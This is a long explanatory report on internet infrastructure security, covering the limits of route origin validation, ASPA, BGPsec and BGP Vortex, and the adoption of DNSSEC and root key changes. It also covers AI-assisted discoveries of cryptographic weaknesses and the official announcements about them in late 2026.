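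These figures cover only IPv6, and the researchers left out the two-thirds of invalid blocks for which the same network also announced an acceptable route. Checking matters most in the remaining cases, so the results don't measure the share of all internet traffic that is misdirected. The share of tests that went towards invalid origins did fall during the study, from 17.9% to 14.0%.

### What origin checks miss

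Route origin validation checks only the origin network listed at the end of a path, so a false path can pass if it ends with the right network's number. In August 2026 an attacker used such a path to divert addresses belonging to the hosting company Hetzner for about 33 hours. According to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware*, the attacker obtained a genuine certificate for 26 domains and sent a tampered update to some servers. Hetzner had a route origin authorization (ROA), but it allowed announcements of much smaller pieces of the block. Everywan (2026) found in public records that the ROA became stricter two days after the hijack ended. A strict ROA limits the damage from such a path but does not prevent it.

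Route leaks also pass origin validation, because the origin is correct. In a leak, a network announces a route that it should have kept to itself, for example by sending one provider's routes to another provider. Traffic then takes an unintended path that may not have the capacity for it.

Other failures are unrelated to the origin or the path. In May 2025, a single malformed announcement caused more than 150,000 routing updates within ten seconds, because some routers closed their connections when they received it. benjojo had reported this kind of fault to router suppliers in 2023. Arista, whose routers were among those that closed connections, changed this behaviour in later software. Servillo and colleagues divide routing attacks into eight classes and conclude that four have no cryptographic defence. They add that almost every incident in those four classes could have been an accident,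 so they may be overstating the risk.

### ASPA and BGPsec

ASPA is designed to detect implausible paths. A normal path climbs from customers to their providers, crosses at most one link between networks of equal standing, and then descends from providers to customers. If a path descends and then climbs again, a customer has probably leaked a route.

Suppose Elm buys service from both Birch and Cedar and accidentally passes Birch's routes to Cedar. The path Cedar receives makes Elm look like Birch's provider. Cedar can reject the path if Birch has published an ASPA that does not list Elm as a provider. If Birch has published no ASPA, the result is unknown and Cedar accepts the route. ASPA can also catch some false paths that have a correct origin, because an impostor that claims to be Elm's provider will not be on Elm's list.

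The number of networks with an ASPA record grew from 87 to 556 (about 0.5% of all networks) during 2025, according to Job Snijders's yearly review for APNIC (2026). Much of the growth came after registries made it easy for their members to publish these records. *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the number had reached 4,136, or about 5% of networks, by 16 November 2026. It had risen by about 90 in a week, and at that pace the remaining networks would take about 16 years.

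But a few large networks can do more than their number suggests. Zhang looked at 70 networks whose ASPAs declare that they have no provider. Eight belonged to large carriers, and seven of those eight each appeared on paths to about four-fifths of all announced blocks. Of the 70 networks, 53 appeared on no path. Servillo and colleagues cite an estimate that adoption by well-placed networks could reduce the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96%. This forecast assumes that networks check paths as well as publish lists. In January 2026, hardware makers were still working on ASPA support, and in November its specification was still a draft.

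BGPsec, which the IETF published in 2017, offers a stronger guarantee because each network signs the path as it passes an announcement on. Servillo and colleagues describe it as "essentially undeployed". SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl domain, says in *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly* that BGPsec has to wait for the next generation of routing systems.

The average path visible from APNIC's router crosses 4.7 networks, and one network without BGPsec is enough to break the chain of signatures. If half of all networks used BGPsec, scattered at random, only about 3% of five-network paths would have complete signatures. Even at 90% adoption, the figure would be 59%. By contrast, a single large carrier that checks route origins can block an invalid route for all its customers. Modern routers can handle BGPsec's cryptography, according to Servillo and colleagues, so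 faster hardware alone would not solve the problem of partial adoption.

### Filters against forged source addresses

Every packet carries a source address, which the recipient uses to reply. A computer can put a false address there, for example to hide the origin of an attack or to direct unwanted replies to someone else. A network can guard against this with an anti-spoofing filter, which discards outgoing packets whose source address does not belong to the network or its customers.

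As with filtering customers' route announcements, the network that installs the filter pays for it and risks blocking legitimate traffic, while the benefit goes mainly to potential victims elsewhere. Networks therefore have less incentive to install it than to check route origins, which at least helps keep their own traffic on the right path.

Networks without these filters are easy to find. Tian and colleagues needed some for their traceroutes, and a scan found about a million suitable devices in 2,116 networks. The count of networks is a minimum, because the scan looked for only one type of device and could not detect missing filters in networks without such devices.

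### BGP Vortex

*BGP Vortex* (Stöger, January 2026) describes a weakness that would remain even if every address holder signed ROAs and every network checked them. Certain combinations of common routing policies can make large networks switch back and forth between routes without settling, and the resulting flood of updates can overload routers in other networks. The announcements follow BGP's rules, so a ROA gives no reason to reject them.

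Stöger and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that 21 of the 30 largest networks supported these policies, and they estimated that a coordinated attack could affect up to 96% of all networks. In a small laboratory network, one such loop delayed routing changes by up to 40 seconds and interrupted connections for about 37 seconds. The 96% estimate is based on public data about how networks connect, and the delays were measured on a handful of routers, so the effect on the real internet could be quite different.

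Operators can limit how often their routers accept or send changes, but this also slows legitimate changes and does not remove the cause. Stöger recommends that operators check that their policies cannot produce such loops. The largest networks could make a substantial difference by themselves, since the loops form between them. Stöger also suggests replacing BGP with SCION, a design from the same research group. That would require far more organizations to act than RPKI did.

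### Is RPKI itself fragile?

RPKI has also added systems that can fail. In January 2024 a hacker used a leaked password to log into Orange España's account at its regional registry and changed its RPKI settings. Many of the company's routes became invalid, so networks that checked origins rejected them, as they were designed to. At least one route lost more than 80% of its usual reach.

The repositories are another concern. Risky Bulletin's *RPKI infrastructure sits on shaky ground* reports on a 2026 study of 64 repository servers by researchers at Tsinghua and Fudan universities. Of these servers, 31 had names without DNSSEC signatures, and 55 depended on DNS servers whose addresses had no ROA. The researchers estimated that an attack on the most critical server could disrupt origin checks in 65% to 83% of networks.

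Schulmann and Vogel blame the design, which they consider needlessly complex. Every ROA carries two signatures, for example, although one would be enough. They note that networks mostly rely on three validator programs, in which earlier research had found 18 vulnerabilities. Their simplified version processed the same data 20 times faster and would have prevented at least ten of those flaws.

RPKI's defenders reply that it works well in practice. Snijders's review describes the system as "working pretty well", and a validator could process all of the world's RPKI data in 35 seconds on an ordinary four-core computer, excluding download time. Researchers at Roma Tre University and UCLouvain examined whether changes to ROAs were destabilizing BGP. Domain Brief's *RPKI verursacht weniger als ein Prozent der BGP-Updates* (2026) reports that they attributed only 0.116% of IPv4 routing updates to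 such changes in August 2025, up from 0.069% in May 2024. Even the 0.116% figure is probably too high, because they counted every update to an affected address block for up to three hours after a change.

These replies show that RPKI copes with normal use, but they don't address deliberate attacks on its servers. A better reply is that the system usually fails safely. If a validator loses all its data, every route becomes "not found". Networks still accept "not found" routes, so they lose protection but stay connected. Losing only some of the data is more dangerous. If Elm's ROA survives but Fern's does not, networks will reject Fern's legitimate route.

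The server count may also exaggerate the exposure, since most ROA data comes from a few large repositories, which are better protected than the small ones. *Your Router Trusts Its Validator. But Who's Watching the Validator?* (2026) reports that registries have strengthened their side of the system, while failures in an operator's own validator often go unnoticed. Chung found that 52% of the networks that checked routes themselves relied on a single validator, although the IETF recommends several. Each of those operators could add a second validator without waiting for anyone else.

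## How long signed domain names have taken to spread

DNSSEC has spread even more slowly than RPKI, which covered half of IPv4 routes in about 13 years. The organizations that run the DNS root began signing it in July 2010. By 2025, about 36% of users relied on resolvers that check signatures, but only about 7% of domains had a secure delegation, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). At the average pace since 2010, it would take roughly another 90 years for half of all domains to have a secure delegation.

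### From the root key to a signed answer

A signed domain usually has two pairs of keys, as Müller, Thomas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root*. The domain's operator uses one pair to sign ordinary records, such as the address of www.example.com, and the other, the key-signing key, only to sign the domain's list of public keys.

In a secure delegation, the .com zone contains a fingerprint of example.com's key-signing key, and .com's operator signs that fingerprint. The root zone likewise contains a signed fingerprint of .com's key-signing key.

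A resolver needs only the root's key-signing key in advance. It uses that key to check the root's list of keys. It then uses the root's keys to check the fingerprint of .com's key, .com's keys to check the fingerprint of example.com's key, and example.com's keys to check the address.

If every signature is valid, the resolver passes on the answer and marks it as authenticated. If a signature is wrong or expired, the resolver returns an error, and the website appears to be down. If a secure delegation is missing along the chain, the resolver passes on the answer as ordinary unsigned DNS.

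Several parties therefore have to act, and any of them can finish years before the others. The DNS operator, which runs the domain's name servers, signs the domain. The registry, which runs the parent zone, adds the secure delegation. It normally does this at the request of the registrar, the company that registered the name for the owner. The resolver's operator turns on checking of signatures.

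Pakistan's .pk had no DNSSEC on 5 October 2026, according to CircleID's *Pakistan's .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates*. By the evening of 9 October, .pk was signed and had a secure delegation in the root. A scan of 158,561 .pk domains two days later found only one with a complete chain of trust. The owners of another 1,230 had signed their domains, but .pk did not yet contain secure delegations for them, so resolvers treated them as unsigned.

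About 98% of users in Ghana use resolvers that check signatures, up from roughly 20% five years earlier, mainly because one mobile operator, MTN Ghana, turned on checking across its network. But in September 2026 the root still had no secure delegation for Ghana's country domain, .gh, according to CircleID's *DNSSEC Validation Climbs Across Africa Ahead of Root Key Rollover*. Without it, those resolvers can verify signed .com names but not .gh names.

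Even when a domain's chain of signatures is complete, DNSSEC's protection stops at the resolver. *A Survey and Evaluation Framework for Secure DNS Resolution* (2025) notes that most devices leave the checking of signatures to the resolver, and that DNSSEC does not protect the connection between the resolver and the user.

### Fifteen years of adoption

Misell, Steurer and colleagues (2025) scanned 287.6 million domains for *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals*, the largest recent count of signed domains. They found 15.8 million that were correctly signed with a complete chain of trust. Another 3.1 million had signatures but no secure delegation, 640,000 failed validation, and 268.1 million had no DNSSEC.

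The table sets that result beside other measurements since the root's signing.

| Date | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Domains with DNSSEC | 0.6% to 1.0% |
| Around November 2023 | Users behind checking resolvers | about 31% |
| April 2025 | Domains with a complete, valid chain | 5.5% |
| 2025 | Domains with a secure delegation | 7% |
| 2025 | Queries for signed names | 3% |
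| 2025 | Users behind checking resolvers | 36% |
| May 2026 | Users behind checking resolvers | about 35% |

The gap between 5.5% and 7% probably comes from a difference in coverage. Misell and colleagues had only partial lists for some large country domains, including .de and .nl, and left out domains whose name servers all have names inside the domain itself.

The figure for queries comes from *Some DNSSEC Measurements*, a presentation by Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, that uses data from Cloudflare's public resolver. Popular names receive most queries, and the most popular names are mostly unsigned. If signed names are about equally popular with users whose resolvers check signatures and users whose resolvers don't, only about 1% of lookups are for a signed name and have its signature checked.

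Further down the popularity list, signing is about as common as elsewhere. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that 203,395 of 3.9 million ranked domains, or about 5%, had a secure delegation. However, 268,061 had published keys, so at least 24% of the domains with keys lacked the secure delegation needed to complete the chain of trust.

APNIC's figures for users come from its daily advertisement test, which gives every request a new name so that no resolver can answer it from cache. APNIC Labs counts a user as unprotected if even one of the user's resolvers does not check signatures.

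The share of users counted as protected depends on how researchers treat those with mixed results. In September 2026, APNIC counted 55% of African users as fully protected, while the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the root of the domain name system, reported 53%. APNIC's figure would be substantially higher if it included users with mixed results.

The worldwide figure rises slowly partly because some networks have stopped checking signatures. Huston lists an internet provider in Norway with only 4% of users still protected in 2025 and one in South Africa with 7%, along with national figures of about 10% in Romania and Portugal. Over the same period, checking reached 90% of users in Mongolia and 60% in India. One large provider can substantially raise or lower a country's figure, because its customers rarely choose their own resolver.

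The only reason Huston gives is that some of these providers find the case for checking unclear. Another obvious reason not to check is that when a domain owner makes a signing mistake, the website fails only for people whose resolvers check signatures, and those people are likely to blame their provider.

### Why most domains are unsigned

Few owners sign a domain unless their DNS operator does it for them. Seven of the 20 largest operators in the scan did not offer DNSSEC. At most of the others, Misell and colleagues found that no more than a few percent of domains were signed, which they attribute to operators selling DNSSEC as an advanced or premium feature.

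The exceptions are the former Google Domains, which Squarespace now runs, and the French company OVH. Both turn DNSSEC on by default. The two companies ran about 4% of the scanned domains but 36% of the correctly signed ones. About 45% of their domains had a complete chain, but more than half were unsigned. Misell and colleagues think customers switched DNSSEC off because they saw it as a liability, though a scan cannot show customers' reasons.

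Where signing is not automatic, the owner has to help complete the chain. If the DNS operator and the registrar are different companies, the work goes like this:

1. The DNS operator signs the domain and produces the fingerprint for the secure delegation.
2. The owner copies the fingerprint from the operator's website into a form on the registrar's website.
3. The registrar sends it to the registry.
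4. The registry adds it to the parent zone.

The DNS operator and the registrar often have no direct channel to each other, so the domain's owner is, in ICANN's words, "responsible for coordinating" the delegation. The owner may know nothing about DNSSEC, and may have to repeat the process whenever the operator changes the domain's key-signing key. The operator's and registrar's websites may also use different terms for the same data.

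A mistake at any of these steps can take the domain offline for more than a third of users. The owner may not notice if their own network doesn't check signatures. Resolvers also keep a faulty delegation in their caches after the registry corrects it.

Failures have probably not become rarer among owners who sign their domains. Misell and colleagues report a fall from more than 2% of domains in 2017 to 0.2% in 2025, but the two figures are probably not comparable. The 0.2% is a share of all domains, most of which have no signatures that could fail. Of the domains that either passed or failed the check, about 4% failed. The 2017 figure is probably also a share of signed domains, since at most 1% of all domains had DNSSEC then.

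Some of the methods operators use to reduce that risk leave odd traces in the data. Cloudflare accounts for 432,000 of the domains that have signatures but no secure delegation, and for 160,000 of these it also publishes a request to remove the delegation. Misell and colleagues reproduced this by turning DNSSEC on and then off for test domains. Cloudflare keeps signing a domain after the customer switches DNSSEC off, probably because the registry may still hold the old delegation, and removing the signatures before the delegation would make the website unreachable.

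### Automated delegation

Web certificates once required similar manual work, which services such as Let's Encrypt have automated. The IETF has standardized comparable automation for secure delegations in several steps.

Since 2014, a domain's operator has been able to request a change to its delegation by publishing the new version in the domain itself, signed with the existing key. The registry or registrar looks for these requests, checks the signature and updates the parent zone. This works for key changes but not for a domain's first delegation, because the parent zone does not yet contain a fingerprint to check the request against. A 2017 standard also allowed first delegations, but gave registries no cryptographic proof that a request came from the domain's real operator.

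The IETF closed that gap in 2024. The operator now publishes a second copy of the request under the names of its own name servers, in a zone that already has a complete chain of trust. If all the copies agree and the domain would pass the check with the new delegation, the registry installs that delegation, so the owner does not have to copy anything.

According to APNIC, registries that automate delegations include those for .ch (Switzerland), .li (Liechtenstein), .cz (Czechia), .se (Sweden), .cr (Costa Rica), .uz (Uzbekistan) and .za (South Africa). When Misell and colleagues described the 2024 method, only the registries for .ch, .li, .swiss and .whoswho had adopted it. Six of the 20 operators that published the most automated requests were Swiss. Switzerland's registry also gives a discount for signed names, so automation may not be the only reason names are signed there.

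The method works well where operators use it. Only three DNS operators generally published requests in the 2024 form, but 99.9% of the eligible requests were correct. Only 303,000 domains, 0.1% of those scanned, were signed, had a usable request and lacked only the delegation. Even if every signed domain received that delegation, the share with a complete chain would rise only from 5.5% to about 6.6%.

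That estimate leaves out an indirect effect. DNS operators have little reason to sign all their customers' domains if the customers must then complete the setup by hand. Once registries accept automated requests, an operator can protect all its customers with one decision, as OVH does for many of its domains.

Domains ending in .com, the largest group, cannot yet benefit. They numbered 159.4 million at the start of 2026, about 42% of all domains. Country registries set their own technical rules, but the registries for .com and other generic domains need ICANN's approval for such a change, because ICANN must ensure that generic domains work consistently with the same registrars and software. Small differences between the country registries' methods delayed that approval.

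In August 2024, ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) recommended that ICANN support registries that want automation, for example through fast-track approval. It also asked for common guidance. The IETF published this guidance in July 2026, twelve years after the first standard for automated updates, as Sheng and Thomassen's *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation*. The next month, SSAC published a revised report, *DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Record Automation* (2026), which omitted the request because the work was complete.

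The guidance addresses the fear of outages. It recommends that registries reject any update that would make a domain fail the check. It also recommends that they tell resolvers to cache a new delegation for only 5 to 15 minutes, and return to the normal period a few days later. An owner who finds a problem can then undo the change within minutes.

Registrars will also want some control over changes that a registry makes to their customers' domains. *DS Automation Status Extension for the Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP)* (Brown, 2026) proposes a standard way for registrars to turn the automation on or off. Even with ICANN's approval, each generic registry would still decide whether to build the service, and each DNS operator would still decide whether to sign by default.

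Some DNS operators are also slow to update the software that automation depends on. When Misell and colleagues queried the scanned domains for the type of record that carries these requests, the name servers for 7.6 million of them returned an error or did not answer. Since 2003, the standard has required servers to handle record types they do not recognize.

### The first root key change

A domain can replace its key with the help of its parent zone, but the root has no parent, so every resolver that checks signatures must have the new root key before the old one goes out of use. A resolver without it will reject all signed answers.

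Most resolver programs can learn the new key automatically. The root's operators add it to the root's key list and sign the list with the old key. A resolver begins to trust the new key after seeing it on the list for 30 days. Without this wait, someone who stole the old key could sign a list containing their own key, and resolvers would trust that key immediately.

When the root's operators signed it in 2010, they were generally expected to replace the key after about five years. Planning began in 2013, stopped while the US government prepared to hand over its oversight of the root, and resumed in 2015. ICANN generated the new key in October 2016, published it in the root in July 2017 and planned to switch to it that October. Planners thought that, in the worst case, the switch might leave up to 13% of users unable to look up names.

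ICANN called off the switch two weeks before it was due. Newer resolver software had begun to report which root keys it trusted, and a significant number of resolvers seemed to trust only the old one. Wessels and Arends (2026), who work for Verisign, which maintains the root, and for ICANN, recall that the reports were few and often contradictory. Some resolvers reported keys that the root had never used. Others reported the new key one day and only the old key another, perhaps because several resolvers shared an address.

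The delay gave ICANN and Verisign time to contact software developers who had not added the new key to their programs, and operators whose resolvers did not appear to have it. It also gave other researchers time to work out that the resolvers without the new key served few users.

The switch took place on 11 October 2018. Resolvers could cache the old signature for 48 hours, and Huston's *Analyzing the KSK Roll* (2018) shows it disappearing over that period. Four days after the switch, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption and no sign that many users had lasting problems. ESNOG's *Rotación 2026 de la llave raíz del DNS* notes exceptions, including visible trouble at a mid-sized Irish internet provider.

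CircleID's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019) describes the bigger surprise, a surge in requests for the root's keys after the root's operators marked the old key as revoked in January 2019. Everyone involved had expected the change to have no effect. Verisign's root servers received about 15 million such requests a day before the switch, about 75 million after it, and 1.15 billion by 21 March, nearly 7% of their normal traffic. Users did not notice, but the surge shows that withdrawing an old key can expose faulty systems that got through the switch.

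### The root key change of October 2026

ICANN had planned to change the key every three years. The pandemic stopped the in-person ceremonies at which staff and outside witnesses handle the key. ICANN generated a replacement in 2023 but had to retire it because the supplier of the hardware protecting it was about to end support. ICANN generated the next key in 2024 and added it to the root in January 2025, 21 months before its first use.

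By March 2025, up to 90% of the resolvers that report their keys trusted the new key, and most of them had added it as soon as the 30 days were up. The share passed 95% only after about 500 days. Automatic updates had therefore brought the new key to most of these resolvers within two months, and more than a year of extra time added only a few percentage points. About 3.5% of the resolvers still listed the 2010 key seven years after it was revoked.

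These figures count resolvers, and nobody knew how many users the remaining few percent served. APNIC tried to find out through its advertisements, using a test that some resolvers support. These resolvers return an error for certain names, depending on which root keys they trust. A user's browser tries to load items under those names, and which ones load should show whether the user's resolvers trust the new key.

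Huston (2026), in *Rolling the Root Key*, reports that the results made little sense and concludes, "We just don't know." In April 2026, fewer than 20% of users behind checking resolvers appeared to have the new key. When APNIC added one more item to the test to improve its accuracy, the figure fell from 17% to 12%, although the resolvers had presumably not changed. Devices that receive an error try other resolvers, which may not support the test, and more users seem to have dropped out as the test grew longer.

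So ICANN went ahead on 11 October 2026 without a reliable estimate of the harm. On 15 October it announced that it had completed the change as planned and was assessing reports that some systems were affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry.

Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outages in the first days of the root zone's key change, and the public resolvers of Google and Cloudflare worked normally. An administrator reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer find signed domains, so email was not going out. The owner of a home router found that its firmware contained only the old key. These failures involved older equipment, whereas Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, had warned before the switch about AI-written code with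 its own DNS settings.

The disruption may have been larger than it looked, because a device with a second resolver that does not check signatures would have kept working with less protection, without its owner noticing. The process is also unfinished, as the root's operators will not revoke the old key until 11 January 2027. The same step caused the flood of requests in 2019.

Even so, both changes went far better than the 13% worst case. They suggest that nearly every resolver can handle a key change if its software makes the change automatically and the old and new keys overlap for long enough. ICANN could also set one date for everyone, whereas no one can set a deadline for all domain owners to sign.

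Replacing the root key would be harder in an emergency. If someone stole the key, ICANN could not wait 21 months, but resolvers that learn keys automatically would still need 30 days to accept a new one. At the pace of early 2025, around a tenth of the reporting resolvers would lack the new key after two months. Neither key change tested a new signature algorithm, which ICANN plans to introduce with the next key.

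### Does web encryption make DNSSEC unnecessary?

Sceptics argue that web certificates already protect users from impostor sites, even when a DNS answer is false. Huston observes that all the heavily used unsigned names have certificates, which makes the extra benefit of DNSSEC hard to identify. The operators of these names appear to worry more about an outage caused by DNSSEC than about an attack on their DNS.

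DNSSEC can also introduce new weaknesses, such as KeyTrap. A genuine DNS answer doesn't help if an attacker uses BGP to divert traffic meant for the correct address.

DNSSEC's supporters reply that DNS carries more than website addresses. Wessels and Arends say that it also helps secure email and confirm relationships between domain names. These uses may involve no browser to check a certificate and no person to see a warning. Wessels and Arends have an interest in DNSSEC's success because their employers run the root and .com, but the way email is delivered supports their point. A mail server has to look up where to deliver each message, and a false answer can send the message to the wrong place.

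The certificates also depend on DNS, which certificate authorities use to check who controls a domain. New industry rules require the authorities to check DNS signatures. If a domain is signed, an authority that does this will reject a false answer that could otherwise have led it to issue a genuine certificate to an impostor.

This reply is stronger than the general case for DNSSEC because it does not depend on how many users check signatures. The relatively few organizations that issue certificates provide this protection to a domain owner who signs today, even if most visitors' resolvers ignore the signatures. For a popular website, whether signing is worth the risk of an outage depends largely on how likely a signing mistake is. Automated delegation could therefore do more to make signing worthwhile than further growth in the number of users whose resolvers check signatures.

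## Replacing cryptography that has been weakened

RPKI, DNSSEC and web certificates all rely on digital signatures. A signature algorithm is secure only while nobody knows a practical way to solve the mathematical problem behind it. In 2026, AI models began to find better ways to attack such problems, and on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No patch can remove such a weakness from an algorithm, so its users have to move to a different one.

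### AI findings up to November 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two results by the model Claude Mythos Preview. One is an attack on HAWK, a signature algorithm that NIST was considering as a future post-quantum standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, it reduces the estimated work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

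Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the finding in June. They confirmed it and withdrew HAWK from NIST's process, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026). HAWK was still only a candidate, so nobody had to replace anything.

The other result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's safety margin. The model found an attack on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The attack does not work on full AES, and even on the 7-round version it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which is far more than is possible.

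As with bug reports, checking the attacks took a lot of human effort. The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because the team could run it against a small version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the key.

Google DeepMind's result in November concerned RSA, an older algorithm that relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make legacy 1,024-bit keys easier to attack, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Shared internet systems had largely stopped using 1,024-bit keys by then. Industry rules barred them from web certificates after 2013, and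 the DNS root's everyday signing key went from 1,024 to 2,048 bits in 2016.

The largest RSA number publicly factored has 896 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher factored it in September with Claude's help and idle graphics processors, 16 days after the previous record. The advances of 2026 came from models that helped people develop and run mathematical methods. Training a model to guess the factors directly has worked much less well. In *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026), a model with 12 billion parameters factored one of 15,523 numbers of 68 bits. Ordinary methods factor a number of that size in well under a second.

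AI has also raised questions about the replacements. NIST's main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published a new attack on some of these problems. It had shared the work two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of 21 cryptographers, according to *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026).

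The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) finds that the attack falls far short of compromising the standards. It requires a large quantum computer, and at the key sizes now in use it takes vastly more computation than previously known attacks. But it suggests that larger keys would add less security than people had believed, and the group expects others to improve the attack. The group still recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, and it advises designers to combine algorithms based on different mathematics and to make each one easy to replace.

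### The announcements of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA urged operators and suppliers of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

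Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the discovery by pointing organizations to its existing timetable. The NSA had briefed the NCSC, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. The NCSC said the discovery concerned algorithms now in use but posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

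Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave the fullest account of the weaknesses on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics underlying the cryptography and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and they are unrelated to the lattice papers of 30 November.

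The companies and agencies left the following unsaid:

- **The algorithms.** Nobody with official knowledge of the findings has publicly identified the algorithms. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, notes that the NSA did not specify the affected systems either.
- **The severity.** Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that the agencies did not disclose how much security the algorithms have lost or what an attack would cost.
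- **The equipment an attacker would need.** None of the statements makes clear whether an ordinary computer would be enough.
- **The methods and dates.** Anthropic and OpenAI are deliberately withholding how they found the weaknesses and exactly when.
- **The overlap.** The companies did not reveal whether they had found the same weakness or different ones.
- **Earlier discovery.** Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew. Nobody has answered publicly.
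- **Publication.** Neither company gave a date for releasing the details.

Readers therefore cannot tell from these statements whether routing, naming or web certificates depend on a weakened algorithm. Outsiders have tried to infer this from the NSA's technical guidance. Hurst, who has carried out cryptographic migrations, doubts this can work, because the NSA was already recommending much the same algorithms in 2025.

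On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian thinks this statement refers to the published lattice papers, not the private findings. If so, the public assurance that the private findings leave those standards intact comes from the two companies that made the findings.

If replacement takes years, a weakness can pose "no immediate threat" and still be a reason to "immediately accelerate" the work. It is also harder to keep a weakness secret for years than for the roughly 100 days of KeyTrap's embargo, whose end date depended on suppliers who could finish their own patches. If other researchers found the same mathematical weakness at an average rate of once a year, the chance that nobody would find it before the end of 2030 would be about 2%. The actual rate is unknown, but the companies warned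 that "American labs are not the only research labs".

Soghoian also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the labs' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for resuming it. Such a halt could delay these labs' next finding but would not stop researchers elsewhere.

### Why a new algorithm takes longer than a patch

An operator who patches a resolver against KeyTrap protects its users at once, whether or not anyone else installs the patch. A new signature algorithm protects people only after several groups have finished their work. For web certificates, the steps are roughly these:

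1. Standards bodies specify the algorithm and how certificates should carry it.
2. Makers of browsers and server software add support, and users install the new versions.
3. Certificate authorities create new root keys, and browser makers add them to the list of keys that browsers trust.
4. Website operators obtain new certificates, while keeping the old kind for visitors with older browsers.
5. Browsers stop accepting the old algorithm.

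The fifth step provides the protection. Suppose Elm's website has a new certificate, but attackers have learned to forge signatures under the old algorithm. They can forge an old-style certificate in Elm's name, and any browser that still accepts the old kind will trust it, even if the browser also supports the new kind. This is a downgrade attack, in which the attacker gets someone to rely on the weaker of two options. Elm cannot prevent it alone because, as Hurst explains, every program that trusts an old root key remains exposed if attackers can forge certificates under it.

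Browser makers have to decide when to reject a weakened algorithm. Rejecting it too early cuts off websites that have not switched to a replacement, but waiting for the last website to switch leaves everyone exposed.

Changing algorithms is less disruptive in DNSSEC. A domain's owner can sign it with two algorithms at once, and a resolver may accept an answer if either signature is valid. The owner can then remove the old algorithm's fingerprint from the secure delegation. Resolvers that don't support the new algorithm will treat the domain as unsigned, so its website stays reachable but their users lose DNSSEC's protection.

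But a domain owner's switch to a stronger algorithm has its full effect only after the zones above the domain have also dropped the weak one. If attackers could forge the signatures of .com or the root, they could replace Elm's secure delegation with one for their own key, however strong Elm's new algorithm was.

Organizations also have to find every place where they use an algorithm. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance starts with an inventory and asks operators to identify equipment they cannot patch. Some devices check updates with hardware that has the algorithm built in, so the owner may have to replace a circuit board or the whole device.

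### Algorithms now in use

The shared systems differ in how much choice they give each operator.

| System | Signature algorithms now in use | Who can choose another |
|---|---|---|
| RPKI certificates and ROAs | RSA with 2,048-bit keys | Nobody alone, because the standard permits only this one |
| DNS root | RSA with 2,048-bit keys | ICANN and Verisign, once resolvers support it |
| Signed domains | Mostly RSA and ECDSA | Each domain's DNS operator, from a standard list |
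| Web certificates | RSA with at least 2,048 bits, or ECDSA | Certificate authorities and websites, within industry rules |

ECDSA is a signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. Its keys and signatures are much shorter than RSA's. A large quantum computer could break both, so all four systems will eventually need post-quantum replacements, regardless of what the December findings are about.

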